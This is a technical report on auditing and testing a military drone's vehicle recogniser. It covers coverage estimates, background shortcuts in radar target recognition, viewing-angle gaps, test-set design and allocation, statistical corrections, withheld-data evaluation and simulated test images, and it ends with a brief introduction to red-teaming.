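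Pal and colleagues calculated the blind-spot mass for two unrelated datasets, one of 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and the other of 275 hospital admissions. With τ at 5, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% for both. They took this as evidence that most real situations are covered by too little data, whatever the field.

But the figure depends heavily on how finely the conditions are divided. The paper presents its method as a Good-Turing estimate, but these results are the observed share of recordings or admissions whose condition appears fewer than five times. Each such condition can account for at most four items, so with K conditions and n items the figure can't exceed 4K/n.

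| Data and division | Conditions | Items | Highest possible figure at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist sensors, by activity only | 12 | 1,674 | 3% |
| PAMAP2, a public activity dataset, by activity only | 14 | 1,533 | 4% |
| PAMAP2, by activity and tilt | 44 | 1,533 | 11% |
| PAMAP2, by activity, tilt and intensity | 78 | 1,533 | 20% |

Pal and colleagues reached 94.9% on the wrist data only by dividing tilt and movement so finely that the recordings fell into at least 397 conditions. The figure would be 100% if every recording had its own condition. They divided the hospital admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. With 20 broad groups of illness instead, the figure could not have exceeded 80/275, or 29%. The match between the two datasets is therefore better explained by how they were divided than by any general property of machine learning.

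Switching to a proper Good-Turing estimate would not solve this. Auditors would leave out one item at a time and check whether fewer than five others shared its condition, so they would count conditions seen up to five times instead of four. The limit for the 12 activities would rise only from 3% to 4%.

The drone recogniser has the same problem. If auditors divide its 20,000 frames by vehicle type alone, the blind-spot mass at a threshold of five can't exceed 0.16%. If they use all 4,608 full combinations, the limit is 92%. Auditors should choose the division before they calculate the figure, and also report it for coarser and finer divisions. They can check whether the threshold matters by comparing the recogniser's accuracy in conditions with fewer than five training flights to its accuracy in conditions with five or more.

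### The assumption that the future resembles the past

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) states that such estimates can be applied to machine learning only if the training data are a random sample. Good-Turing estimates the chance of a new condition in the next case only if that case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Embedding tests rely on a similar assumption, since a densely populated region is reassuring only if future images fall there too.

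The assumption may be reasonable for a camera that watches the same fence all year. It is much weaker for the drone, even before an enemy starts choosing conditions to defeat it. If crews don't fly in the rain, rain will never appear in their footage, and Good-Turing will correctly predict that their next frame won't show it either. But the estimate doesn't apply to a unit that has to fly in the rain.

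The error can be large. In the winter exercise, about 92% of frames contained a pair of conditions missing from the developers' data. Even if the developers' own flights had given a Good-Turing estimate of 1.5%, that figure would have applied only to more flights like those.

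## Checking that a model recognises the target and not its surroundings

In the earlier example of tanks on grass and cars on paving, a network could score 90% using only the ground. The ground would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the world. Counting records can't show whether the network relies on it.

Training encourages shortcuts because the penalty depends only on the network's answer, not on how it reached it. If the tanks in the training images are usually on grass, detecting grass can reduce the penalty as much as detecting a gun barrel. If the test images come from the same flights, grass predicts the label there too, so the test score stays high even though the network fails on a tank parked on a road.

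### The story of the tanks and the weather

For decades, lecturers have told a probably untrue story about the US Army training a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. In the story, the network seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ on the decade, the army, the cue and even whether the tanks were in sun or under cloud. None can be traced to an original report.

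The story probably began with a conference talk in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting from the audience that a network trained to find tanks had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Kanal and Randall built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs at about that time, but their processing removed overall brightness, so their system may not have been able to make this mistake. By 1992 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had published the story in nearly its present form.

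### Shared backgrounds in MSTAR

This problem is documented in MSTAR, a set of 1990s radar images of ten types of vehicle. In the standard test, developers train on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on images taken at 15 degrees. Networks now score about 99% on this test. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) note in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* that the same individual vehicles appear in both sets. Liu and colleagues report that most of the public images also come from one location.

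Each image contains a vehicle, its radar shadow and clutter, which is the echo from the ground around it. Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods scored highly by using clutter that the training and test images shared. They warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes these warnings and the research that followed.

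In a radar image, grass can reveal the type of vehicle standing on it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and moisture of vegetation all affect how it reflects radar. They found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to the surrounding clutter differed between vehicle types, and that these differences were similar in the training and test images. The collection records that might explain this are not public.

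Li and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the image contributes to a network's answer. They replaced the target (T), shadow (S) or clutter (C) with noise and recorded v, the network's score for the correct vehicle, for every combination of regions left visible. The contribution of clutter is its average effect over every order in which the regions could be added:

φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

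This is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint gain fairly among players. Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. The network with the largest share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so choosing a network by its MSTAR accuracy would have selected the one that relied most on clutter.

These percentages are approximate, because a network may respond strangely to noise it never saw in training. Blank areas cause the same problem. In another experiment that Shaya cites, removing the clutter reduced a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and some of that loss may be due to the unfamiliar input.

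### Training a network without the vehicle

Shaya avoided this problem by training a separate network for each kind of masked image, so that the mask was the same in training and testing. There were four inputs:

- the full image
- the background only, with a square around the vehicle set to zero
- the vehicle only, with everything outside such a square set to zero
- the position of the mask only, with no radar image at all

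The square had a fixed size for each test. If it had fitted each vehicle closely, the network could have used its outline to tell a car from a bus. The mask-position input tested whether the network could identify a vehicle's type from its place in the image. Shaya trained each network three times from different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, to check that the results didn't depend on those choices.

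The experiment used MSTAR and the newer ATRNet-STAR, for which Liu and colleagues flew a drone-borne radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle. They count 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this includes each image in two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 if each is counted once. ATRNet-STAR has two relevant splits. One divides the images at random, and the other uses sandstone and bare-soil scenes for training and urban, factory and woodland scenes for testing.

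These are the average accuracies for ConvNeXt, a modern network that had first learned from ordinary photographs:

| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | Not needed, as vehicles are centred | 5.2% | 5.2% |
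| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With the vehicle removed from the image, the network still identified it correctly about seven times as often as chance on MSTAR and 25 times as often on ATRNet-STAR. The position of the mask explains little of this accuracy. Collecting images in five kinds of scene had therefore not stopped the network from relying on the vehicle's surroundings.

The 73.3% measures how much the background reveals about the vehicle, not how much an ordinary network relies on the background. The vehicle-only network scored 98.5%, so a network trained on full MSTAR images could have used either cue or both, and an auditor can't tell which from a score of 99% on this test.

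The masks were also imperfect. On ATRNet-STAR the square was 80 pixels wide, while the typical box around a vehicle was 45, so about two-thirds of the "vehicle only" picture was still surroundings. The "background only" picture may have contained some of the vehicle's shadow. Seen from 15 degrees, a car 1.5 metres high casts a radar shadow about 5.6 metres long, which would extend beyond the square if a pixel covers 12 to 15 centimetres. Other researchers reached 77% on MSTAR from shadows alone, so the remaining shadow could affect the "background only" score. Testers could check this by separately scoring the images taken from 60 degrees, where the same shadow would be less than a metre long.

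Leakage probably contributed too, because the random split puts images of the same parked vehicle from neighbouring directions into both training and test data.

Auditors could run the same test on the drone recogniser's data. They would cover every vehicle with a square large enough for the biggest one, train a network on what was left and test it on images from other flights. If 40% of the images showed tanks, the network would have to beat 40%, since it could score that by always answering "tank". Unlike a balance score, this test could reveal a cue that nobody had recorded, such as a slight blur in the tank images.

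The test examines the dataset, so auditors can run it without the supplier's network. To test the network too, they need to change the background but keep the vehicle. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to 50–60% when they swapped the background clutter in the test images.

### What happened in new scenes

The scene change gives better evidence that the network had relied on the background. The full-image network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes but only 22.8% in new scenes. The vehicle-only network scored 8 points higher in the new scenes, and it did better in urban, factory and woodland scenes alike. This supports Liu and colleagues' suspicion that the background interfered with recognition.

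It also shows that the background was not the main cause of the failure. The vehicle-only network fell from 94.7% to 30.8%, a loss of 64 percentage points, compared with 74 for the full-image network. Some of that loss may come from the surroundings left inside the square. Liu and colleagues also describe vehicles partly hidden by buildings, and echoes from trees that overlap those from vehicles. A mask around the vehicle would not remove either effect.

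Testers should therefore test the drone recogniser on some footage from places that don't appear in its training data. Splitting the data by flight isn't enough if every crew filmed the same valley.

Pretraining a network on radar images may not make it rely more on the vehicle. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which was pretrained by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. Its scores on full images were almost the same as ConvNeXt's, at 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on the random split of ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% and 67.5%, 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. Filling in hidden patches may have taught it a lot about the texture of terrain, though nobody has tested that explanation.

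In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone. It did worse than ConvNeXt in Shaya's experiment but better in the one by Liu and colleagues, so the ranking probably depends on how each team trained the networks. Auditors should repeat the background test when a supplier changes the pretrained model, even if the headline score stays the same.

### Gaps in viewing angle

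Viewing angle also affects a radar image by changing the length of the shadow and which parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly. ATRNet-STAR contains images taken from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees below the horizontal. Shaya trained networks on each of the 14 possible combinations of one, two or three angles and tested them on the remaining angles. Every network was trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, divided equally among its angles, so adding an angle increased the variety of the data but not the amount.

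Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding training angles did not help unless they were closer to the test angle. With a gap of 15 degrees, networks averaged 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Sometimes an extra angle lowered accuracy. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, but one trained at 15 and 30 scored only 63.9%, because half of its images came from the less useful angle.

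It's therefore more useful for an auditor to report, for each vehicle type, how far each expected viewing angle is from the nearest training images than to report that the dataset "covers three angles".

The fixed budget limits this conclusion, since a developer with more money could add angles without taking images away from the others. More data doesn't necessarily close the gap, however. Liu and colleagues trained a similar network on about 24,000 images from 15 degrees, compared with Shaya's 8,000 or so:

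| Test angle | Shaya, about 8,000 images | Liu and colleagues, about 24,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| 45° | 41.0% | 45.1% |
| 60° | 22.4% | 21.3% |

The extra images helped at the nearest angle and made no clear difference at the furthest.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. Even among Shaya's tests with a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73%, and models generalised worst to 60 degrees. Dong and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR images taken at 17 degrees and tested it at 30, and it still scored 96.4%, but it had to tell apart only four military vehicles rather than 40 civilian ones. Auditors should measure the loss on their own vehicles rather than assume a fixed loss per degree.

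### When filling some gaps makes the others worse

Developers rarely collect images of every vehicle type from a new angle at once. Shaya simulated a partly completed collection by giving 30 of the 40 types images from both an old angle and the test angle, and the other ten images from the old angle only. Each type had 230 images in total. Shaya did this four times so that each type was once among the ten without images from the test angle.

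| Old angle and test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types | Accuracy on the 30 completed types | Missing types' images labelled as a completed type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

In the last row, the figure for the missing types fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, even though none of their images had been removed. The network had seen 60-degree images of only 30 types, so it apparently learned the shortcut that any image from 60 degrees must show one of those. A network guessing at random among the 40 types would have named one of the 30 only 75% of the time.

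The overall score conceals this. If all 40 types are equally common, accuracy at 60 degrees rises from 22.4% to

0.75 × 68.6 + 0.25 × 9.0 = 53.7%.

A developer could truthfully report that the new data had more than doubled accuracy. The dataset's combinatorial coverage would also rise. But a unit mainly concerned with one of the ten missing types would have been better off with the old version.

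The drone dataset has a gap of this kind, because its air-defence vehicles appear only in snow. The network could learn that a vehicle in clear weather is never an air-defence vehicle, and so misclassify an air-defence vehicle in clear weather as a truck. Shaya's experiment involved angles, not weather, so testers should check this prediction. They need images of air-defence vehicles in clear weather, and should score them separately from the rest.

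Developers planning new collections should try to collect data in each condition on every type the recogniser might confuse. If they can't, they should test the recogniser on the missing types before and after adding the new data. A sharp drop in its score would be a reason to keep the old version for that condition.

Shaya proposes a safeguard for systems already in use. Since a radar operator knows the viewing angle, software can compare it with the nearest training angle for each possible vehicle type and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The software has to check every type that might be present, not only the one the network names. For example, if the training data include trucks but not cars at 60 degrees, and the network labels a car at that angle a truck, a check of trucks alone would find no gap and would not send the image to an analyst.

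Under this rule, with ten types missing at 60 degrees, the analyst would have to review every image from that angle unless something else ruled those types out. In practice, the unit would have to stop using the recogniser unaided at 60 degrees until the developers completed the collection.

Shaya describes the errors as confident, but the experiment recorded only which vehicle type the network chose, not how confident it was. The networks also had no "unknown" option. The study tested only three pairs of angles for the partial collection, and used the strength of the radar echo but not its phase. It relied mainly on one ordinary network and one radar model, each trained in one way. Every image showed a vehicle that someone had already located, so the scores leave out vehicles that a detector would miss. The study's methods apply better to a drone with a camera than its percentages do.

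### Remedies and their measured effect

The simplest remedy is to crop the image around the vehicle. In Shaya's experiments, this raised accuracy in new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8% but lowered it on the random split from 90.8% to 87.3%. A developer whose contract rewards accuracy on the random split would therefore have a reason not to crop.

Li and colleagues tried to make the clutter less informative by randomly rescaling its brightness, so that the ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness no longer differed between vehicle types. This reduced the clutter's contribution, but large networks still picked up its texture, which the rescaling had left intact.

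Dong and colleagues added a second network that weights each feature the recogniser extracts, intended to strengthen features of the vehicle and suppress those of the background. On the standard MSTAR test, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points, with the largest gain from 92.8% to 98.6%. But the second network is trained only on vehicle labels, which don't identify the background features. If the background predicts the label in a dataset, the network could reduce its training loss by strengthening background features. The method was tested only on MSTAR, so the gain doesn't show that the recogniser would do better against a new background.

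Other researchers separate the vehicle from its surroundings before recognition. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (Jang, Cho and Kim, 2025) does this without hand-drawn outlines, which are expensive to produce for radar images. On the random split of ATRNet-STAR, the overlap between the separated regions and the true ones averaged 36.8%, compared with 32.2% for the best earlier method. A recogniser given these regions would still lose parts of many vehicles or keep parts of the background.

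Liu and colleagues compared ten networks in new scenes. HDANet, which learned to outline the vehicle as well as name it, scored highest at 33.6%. Two networks that used the phase of the radar signal came next, at 26.1% and 29.7%, but they scored only 21.8% and 28.3% when the viewing angle changed, compared with 43.1% for ConvNeXt. Testers who tried only new scenes or only new viewing angles would have chosen the wrong network for the other condition.

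Shaya suggests three further remedies: fading the background gradually during training, pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds, and penalising a network for attending to anything outside the vehicle's bounding box. Shaya has not yet tested whether any of them still works when the scene changes.

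## Designing the test set

An audit of the developers' data shows which conditions those data can't test. Testers must then decide what mix of conditions to aim for and collect their own images. For the winter campaign, with snow in 40% of encounters, a test set with the same mix would give the expected overall score directly. But it would contain few images of rare conditions, and adding more would distort that score.

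### Keeping two test sets

Brown and colleagues recommend one test set that follows the expected mixture and others that deliberately depart from it, for example with images from a new sensor or of a new threat. Evaluators can set a more lenient requirement for the sets that differ most from the training data.

Testers should report the score on the mirror set, which follows the expected mixture, separately from the scores on these stress sets. A pooled score would depend on how many images of each kind they happened to collect.

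The mirror set can also contain conditions that nobody listed. If testers draw it at random from real winter flights, smoke and mud will appear about as often as crews encounter them. Before a war, those flights have to come from exercises, so the set will lack whatever the exercises leave out.

### How many images a claim needs

Suppose the recogniser names 18 of 20 vehicles correctly in snow at night. The usual formula for the margin of error gives 90% plus or minus 13 points, and so an upper limit of 103%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

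[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so these 20 images are too few to show whether the recogniser meets an 85% requirement.

Showing that failures are rare takes more images. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of n trials without a failure is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. Testers who see 59 trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. To say this about each of the 4,608 full combinations, they would need 59 × 4,608 = 271,872 images, each from a separate situation. The developers made 400 flights in a year, so at that rate and with one usable image per flight, collecting the images would take about 680 years.

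The 59-trial test will also reject many good systems. A recogniser that fails only 2% of the time has a 30% chance of passing. Testers can get the same confidence by allowing one failure in 93 trials, which raises this recogniser's chance of passing to 44%.

### Covering arrays

Testers of ordinary software avoid such numbers by testing small combinations. Most software failures involve only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes, so a test that includes every pair or triple of values should expose most faults. A covering array is a list of test cases that does this with few cases. The following 12 cases cover every pair of values for light, ground and weather, which have 36 full combinations:

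| | Grass | Bare soil | Woodland | Paving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Clear | Rain | Snow | Clear |
| Twilight | Rain | Snow | Clear | Rain |
| Night | Snow | Clear | Rain | Snow |

Each row and each column contains all three kinds of weather, so no pair is missing.

Covering every pair of values across all six factors takes at least 32 cases, because each of the 32 pairings of eight vehicle types with four ground covers needs its own case. The other factors can share those cases, so 32 are enough. Covering every triple takes at least 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 cases, and 128 are also enough. For most lists of factors, nobody knows the minimum. In a NIST example with four two-valued factors, NIST's array uses nine cases to cover all triples, although eight would do. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several programs that generate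 such arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

One image per case is not enough to test a neural network, because a recogniser that fails on 10% of tanks in snow will probably get a single image right. It is better to make 59 different 32-case arrays by shuffling the values, and take one image of each case, than to film the same 32 cases 59 times each. Both methods use 1,888 images and include every pair of values at least 59 times. But each pairing of vehicle and ground occurs in only one case per array, so if testers repeated the same array, all 59 images of a tank on paving might show it at night, in rain and under a net. Shuffling the values varies the other conditions in which each pair appears.

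Even then, 59 correct answers for tanks on paving reflect average performance across the other conditions. The recogniser could still fail every time on one combination, such as a tank on paving in snow at night. For this reason, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) treats covering arrays as a supplement to other methods, such as random testing.

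### Weighting the scores and dividing the budget

A stress set can also produce an estimate for a campaign if testers weight its strata:

A = Σ W_h × a_h

W_h is the expected share of stratum h in the field and a_h is the accuracy measured there. The margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √[Σ W_h² × a_h(1 − a_h) / n_h],

where n_h is the number of independent images in the stratum. In the winter campaign the expected score is 73.6%, from 96% in clear weather and 40% in snow. Its precision depends on how testers divide 1,000 images:

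| Clear images | Snow images | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 5.5 |
| 600 | 400 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 375 | 625 | 1.9 |

The last row is the Neyman allocation, which gives the smallest possible margin. It makes n_h proportional to W_h × S_h, where S_h measures how much results vary within the stratum and equals √[a_h(1 − a_h)] for right-or-wrong answers. Most of the benefit here comes from having enough snow images, and the exact division hardly matters. If images cost different amounts, testers divide each stratum's W_h × S_h by the square root of its cost per image, as *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) explains. With snow images four times as expensive as the others, snow's share drops from 63% to 45%.

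Neyman allocation aims for a precise estimate of the average error rate, so it assigns few images to a rare stratum even when errors there are very serious. Suppose civilian cars make up 5% of encounters and the recogniser errs on 10% of vehicles of every kind. Cars would then get 50 of 1,000 test images. Testers who want to estimate expected harm can multiply each stratum's share of encounters, W_h, by the harm of an error there. If calling a civilian car a military vehicle counts as 20 times as bad as the other errors, cars get 513 images. Somebody has to choose the factor of 20, and it should be written in the test plan so that a commander or lawyer can dispute it.

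The Neyman allocation also requires accuracies that testers don't know in advance. They can estimate these from a small pilot, but the estimates can be badly wrong. If the recogniser is right 80% of the time in some stratum, it has a 33% chance of getting all five images in a five-image pilot right. The estimated variation would then be zero, and the formula would allocate no more images to that stratum.

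Morikawa and colleagues deal with this by choosing one image at a time. After a few images from every stratum, their program draws a plausible value of S_h for each one at random, from a wide range if the stratum has few images and a narrow one if it has many. It then calculates how much one more image would reduce the error, which is proportional to

W_h² × S_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)],

and picks the stratum with the largest reduction. A stratum that looked perfect in the pilot will sometimes draw a high value and get another chance. On a dataset of online comments, this method had 7 to 14% less squared error than equal allocation. Simpler rules that trusted the pilot could be more than ten times worse when the pilot was small.

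A gain of 7 to 14% is worth having if the footage already exists and only the labelling costs money. It is harder to obtain when each choice means sending a crew out to film in particular conditions, such as snow. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) studied methods that choose all the images at once, because organisations usually contract out labelling as a single job. They grouped unlabelled images by how confident the network was in its answers and labelled a random sample from each group. This took as many labels as simple random sampling on one dataset, about a fifth as many on another, and about a tenth as many on a third.

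The savings depend on whether the network's confidence predicts its errors. A recogniser trained on summer data may be as confident when it is wrong in snow as when it is right. The estimate would still be sound because the sample within each group is random, but testers should not count on the savings when they set the budget.

### Borrowing information from similar strata

Some strata will still have only a handful of images. Evaluators usually either score each of these on its own data, which gives very wide uncertainty intervals, or leave it out. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that a statistical model that shares information between groups can give reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

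Suppose the recogniser gets two of five vehicles right in snow at night. From its scores in snow by day and in clear weather at night, a model predicts 70%. The combined estimate is

w × 40% + (1 − w) × 70%, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ² is the variance of the strata around the model's predictions, and σ²/n is the sampling variance of the stratum's own score. If strata typically differ from the prediction by 10 points, τ² is 0.01. With five images, σ²/n is about 0.7 × 0.3/5 = 0.042, so w is about 0.19 and the estimate is 64%. As the number of images grows, w approaches 1 and the estimate depends less on the model's prediction.

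The estimate is good if snow and darkness cause separate problems. If they cause a much worse problem together, for example because headlights on falling snow blind the camera, the estimate will not reflect it. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) reports this kind of error in simulations based on educational tests. For groups averaging about two students per state, heavy borrowing gave intervals that contained the true value more often, but the estimates were less accurate when the group differed from the others. Borrowed estimates are useful for calculating an overall score or deciding where to collect next, but showing that the recogniser is safe in snow at night requires images taken in those conditions.

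Buyers of the same system can also share information. *SureMap* (2024) combines a client's own results for each subgroup with summary statistics from other clients who tested the same model. Two allied armies could do this without exchanging any footage if they defined their strata the same way.

### Testing hundreds of strata at once

Testers who examine all 273 pairs face another problem. If every pair had a failure rate of exactly 5%, each would have a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-trial test, so about 13 unsatisfactory pairs would pass by luck. To be 95% confident that no such pair has passed, testers can divide the allowed 5% error by 273. They then need n large enough that

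0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 / 273,

which is 168 faultless trials instead of 59. With 32 cases per array, that comes to 5,376 images. This correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, is cautious, but it is still far cheaper than testing every full combination.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If testers flag each pair whose score is significantly below average at the 5% level, they can expect around 14 flags even if the recogniser performs equally well on all 273 pairs. The lowest score will also look worse than it should, because it is partly the result of chance. Testers can treat the flags as provisional and photograph each flagged pair again. Scores from the new images don't have this bias, so testers can use them to tell which weaknesses are real.

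### Splitting the data by place and date

Developers should keep all frames from one flight on the same side of the split between training and test data, but that may not be enough. In *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*, Van Etten tested a network that detects and identifies aircraft in satellite images of 75 airfields. Thirty of these airfields also appeared in the training data, photographed on other days, and the network scored 43% higher at those 30 than at the 45 new ones.

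The advantage was small for most aircraft types but large for a few, such as the Chinese H-6 bomber. The network may have learned which bases these aircraft use, or its training images may have included the same parked aircraft. Either way, a test at familiar airfields would have overstated how well the network finds H-6s somewhere new.

Holding back whole locations avoids this but leaves fewer independent cases, often far fewer. If testers hold back eight valleys and the recogniser fails to meet its requirement in two, the Wilson interval for the share of valleys where it would fail runs from 7% to 59%. Thousands more frames from the same eight valleys would hardly narrow that interval.

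The Department of Defense advises testers to check that the training and test data are statistically similar. Taken literally, this could discourage them from reserving whole locations for the test set. A sensible reading is that the two sets should come from different places but have similar vehicles, weather and light when the aim is to estimate ordinary performance. The department also recommends that testers help divide the data, which is easier than working out afterwards how it was divided.

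### How withheld data wear out

Once developers have a test set, it is no longer unseen. Brown and colleagues describe several ways to avoid handing over the complete set. Evaluators can supply the images without labels and score the answers themselves, or they can obtain the model from the developers and run it in private. They can also ask developers to predict their score beforehand. A large gap between the prediction and the result suggests that the model has overfitted its training data.

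Even if a test set is kept secret, every reported score reveals something about it. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of the recogniser, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and testers score them all on the same 1,000 images. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 91.8% by luck. The developers will keep that version and may build the next 20 from it. Brown and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to vary the test data between rounds.

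Testing on new images removes the advantage of having tuned a model to the old ones, but a model can still pass by luck. A recogniser with a 5% failure rate has a 4.8% chance of passing one 59-trial test. If its developers can try 20 times with fresh images, the chance that it passes at least once is 63%. The test report should therefore state the number of attempts.

A government laboratory can hold test data for many developers. NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme in July, and testing was due to begin in August (NIST, 2026, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*). Data providers submit a private dataset and a task. Model providers submit their models, which NIST runs in a closed environment, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests. In the one closest to the drone recogniser,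 models look for public-safety emergencies in images (3,000 trials). The other two use images from quantum devices (641 trials) and genome sequencing (10,000 trials).

The arrangement keeps the test images out of the training data, but it doesn't make them representative of another user's task. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. An army would have to supply its own images. NIST treats submissions as controlled unclassified information, so secret footage would need a separate facility.

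A closed test can report results by stratum. In 2020 NIST tested video surveillance systems on 140 hours of withheld video and published separate results for ordinary and infrared cameras. It also gave developers scores for individual activities on part of the data. Such detail helps developers fix weaknesses but also lets them tune their systems to the test set faster.

These arrangements require the supplier to hand over its model. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations, which use cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). A similar method might work when the supplier won't release its model and the army won't release its images.

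### Synthetic and simulated test images

When conditions are too rare, dangerous or expensive to film, testers can alter real images, for instance by adding fog, or render whole scenes with a simulator. Brown and colleagues suggest increasing an alteration step by step and plotting accuracy against its size, which shows whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly. But they caution that changes to a recorded image can be hard to relate to physical conditions. Fog added by a program may cover the picture evenly, while real fog hides distant vehicles more than near ones.

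Full simulation lets testers try thousands of scenes and then stage a few in the real world. The most faithful version runs the system's actual software in real time, with simulated input for its sensors. The Department of Defense believes any other approach could miss important failures. For the drone recogniser, a simulator that feeds perfect pictures to the network would leave out the compression, vibration and delays that affect it in flight.

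Testers need to compare simulated images with real ones before trusting them. The Department of Defense suggests principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. If the simulated and real images vary in very different ways, something is probably wrong with the simulator. A good match is less informative, because a network may rely on a detail that contributes little to the overall variation, such as the sharpness of a vehicle's edges.

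A more direct check is to stage some scenes twice, once in the simulator and once on a range. Suppose testers do this with 100 scenes:

| | Right on the real image | Wrong on the real image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the simulated image | 76 | 14 |
| Wrong on the simulated image | 2 | 8 |

The recogniser scores 90% in simulation and 78% in reality, so the task is 12 points easier in simulation. Testers can subtract this difference from the score on a larger simulated test. If the recogniser scores 88% on 10,000 simulated scenes of the same kinds, the corrected estimate is 76%. Fogliato and colleagues use the same arithmetic to correct a network's predictions of its own accuracy.

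The correction removes the bias, but in this example it adds little precision. The margin of error is about 7.5 points, compared with 8.1 for the 100 real images alone. The 10,000 simulated scenes could replace many real ones only if the simulator predicted much more reliably which real scenes cause errors.

Simulation also has a limit that better graphics won't remove. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its methods can't validate a simulation in regions without live test data if the system's behaviour there may be highly nonlinear. Neural networks often behave that way, and testers most want a simulation where they have no live data. If testers check simulated snow against real snow and the two match, that is little evidence that simulated smoke is accurate.

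Much of the measured evidence on synthetic data concerns its use for training rather than testing. CosmiQ Works' *RarePlanes* dataset has 253 real satellite scenes with 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft, and 50,000 synthetic images with about 630,000 aircraft. In follow-on experiments, Van Etten adjusted the synthetic images to look more like real ones and added them to the training data, which helped most with rare aircraft. The score for the MiG-29, the rarest type, rose more than twentyfold compared with training on real images only, but since the highest possible score is 1, it must have started below 0.05. Some types improved little or not at all, and Van Etten concluded that getting value from synthetic data often takes considerable effort.

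All these scores came from real test images, so they show that a network can learn something useful about real aircraft from synthetic images. They don't show that accuracy on synthetic images would predict accuracy on real ones, because a synthetic image can be good enough for training and still be much easier or harder than the real scene.

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) examined synthetic test data, though with records about people instead of images. For small subgroups, the synthetic records gave a better estimate of the model's true accuracy than the limited real test set did, and they correctly identified the groups on which the model did badly. This is encouraging for strata with a few real examples from which a generator can learn, but it offers no support for using synthetic data in conditions with none. If the drone recogniser fails in simulated smoke, testers have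 a good reason to film real smoke, but even if it succeeds, they still need real footage before they can clear it for use in smoke.

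## Red-teaming to find untested conditions

A red team is a group that plays the opponent to find weaknesses before a real opponent does. Armed forces used red teams before software developers did. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the practice began as an exercise in critical thinking but, for generative AI such as chatbots, has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models.

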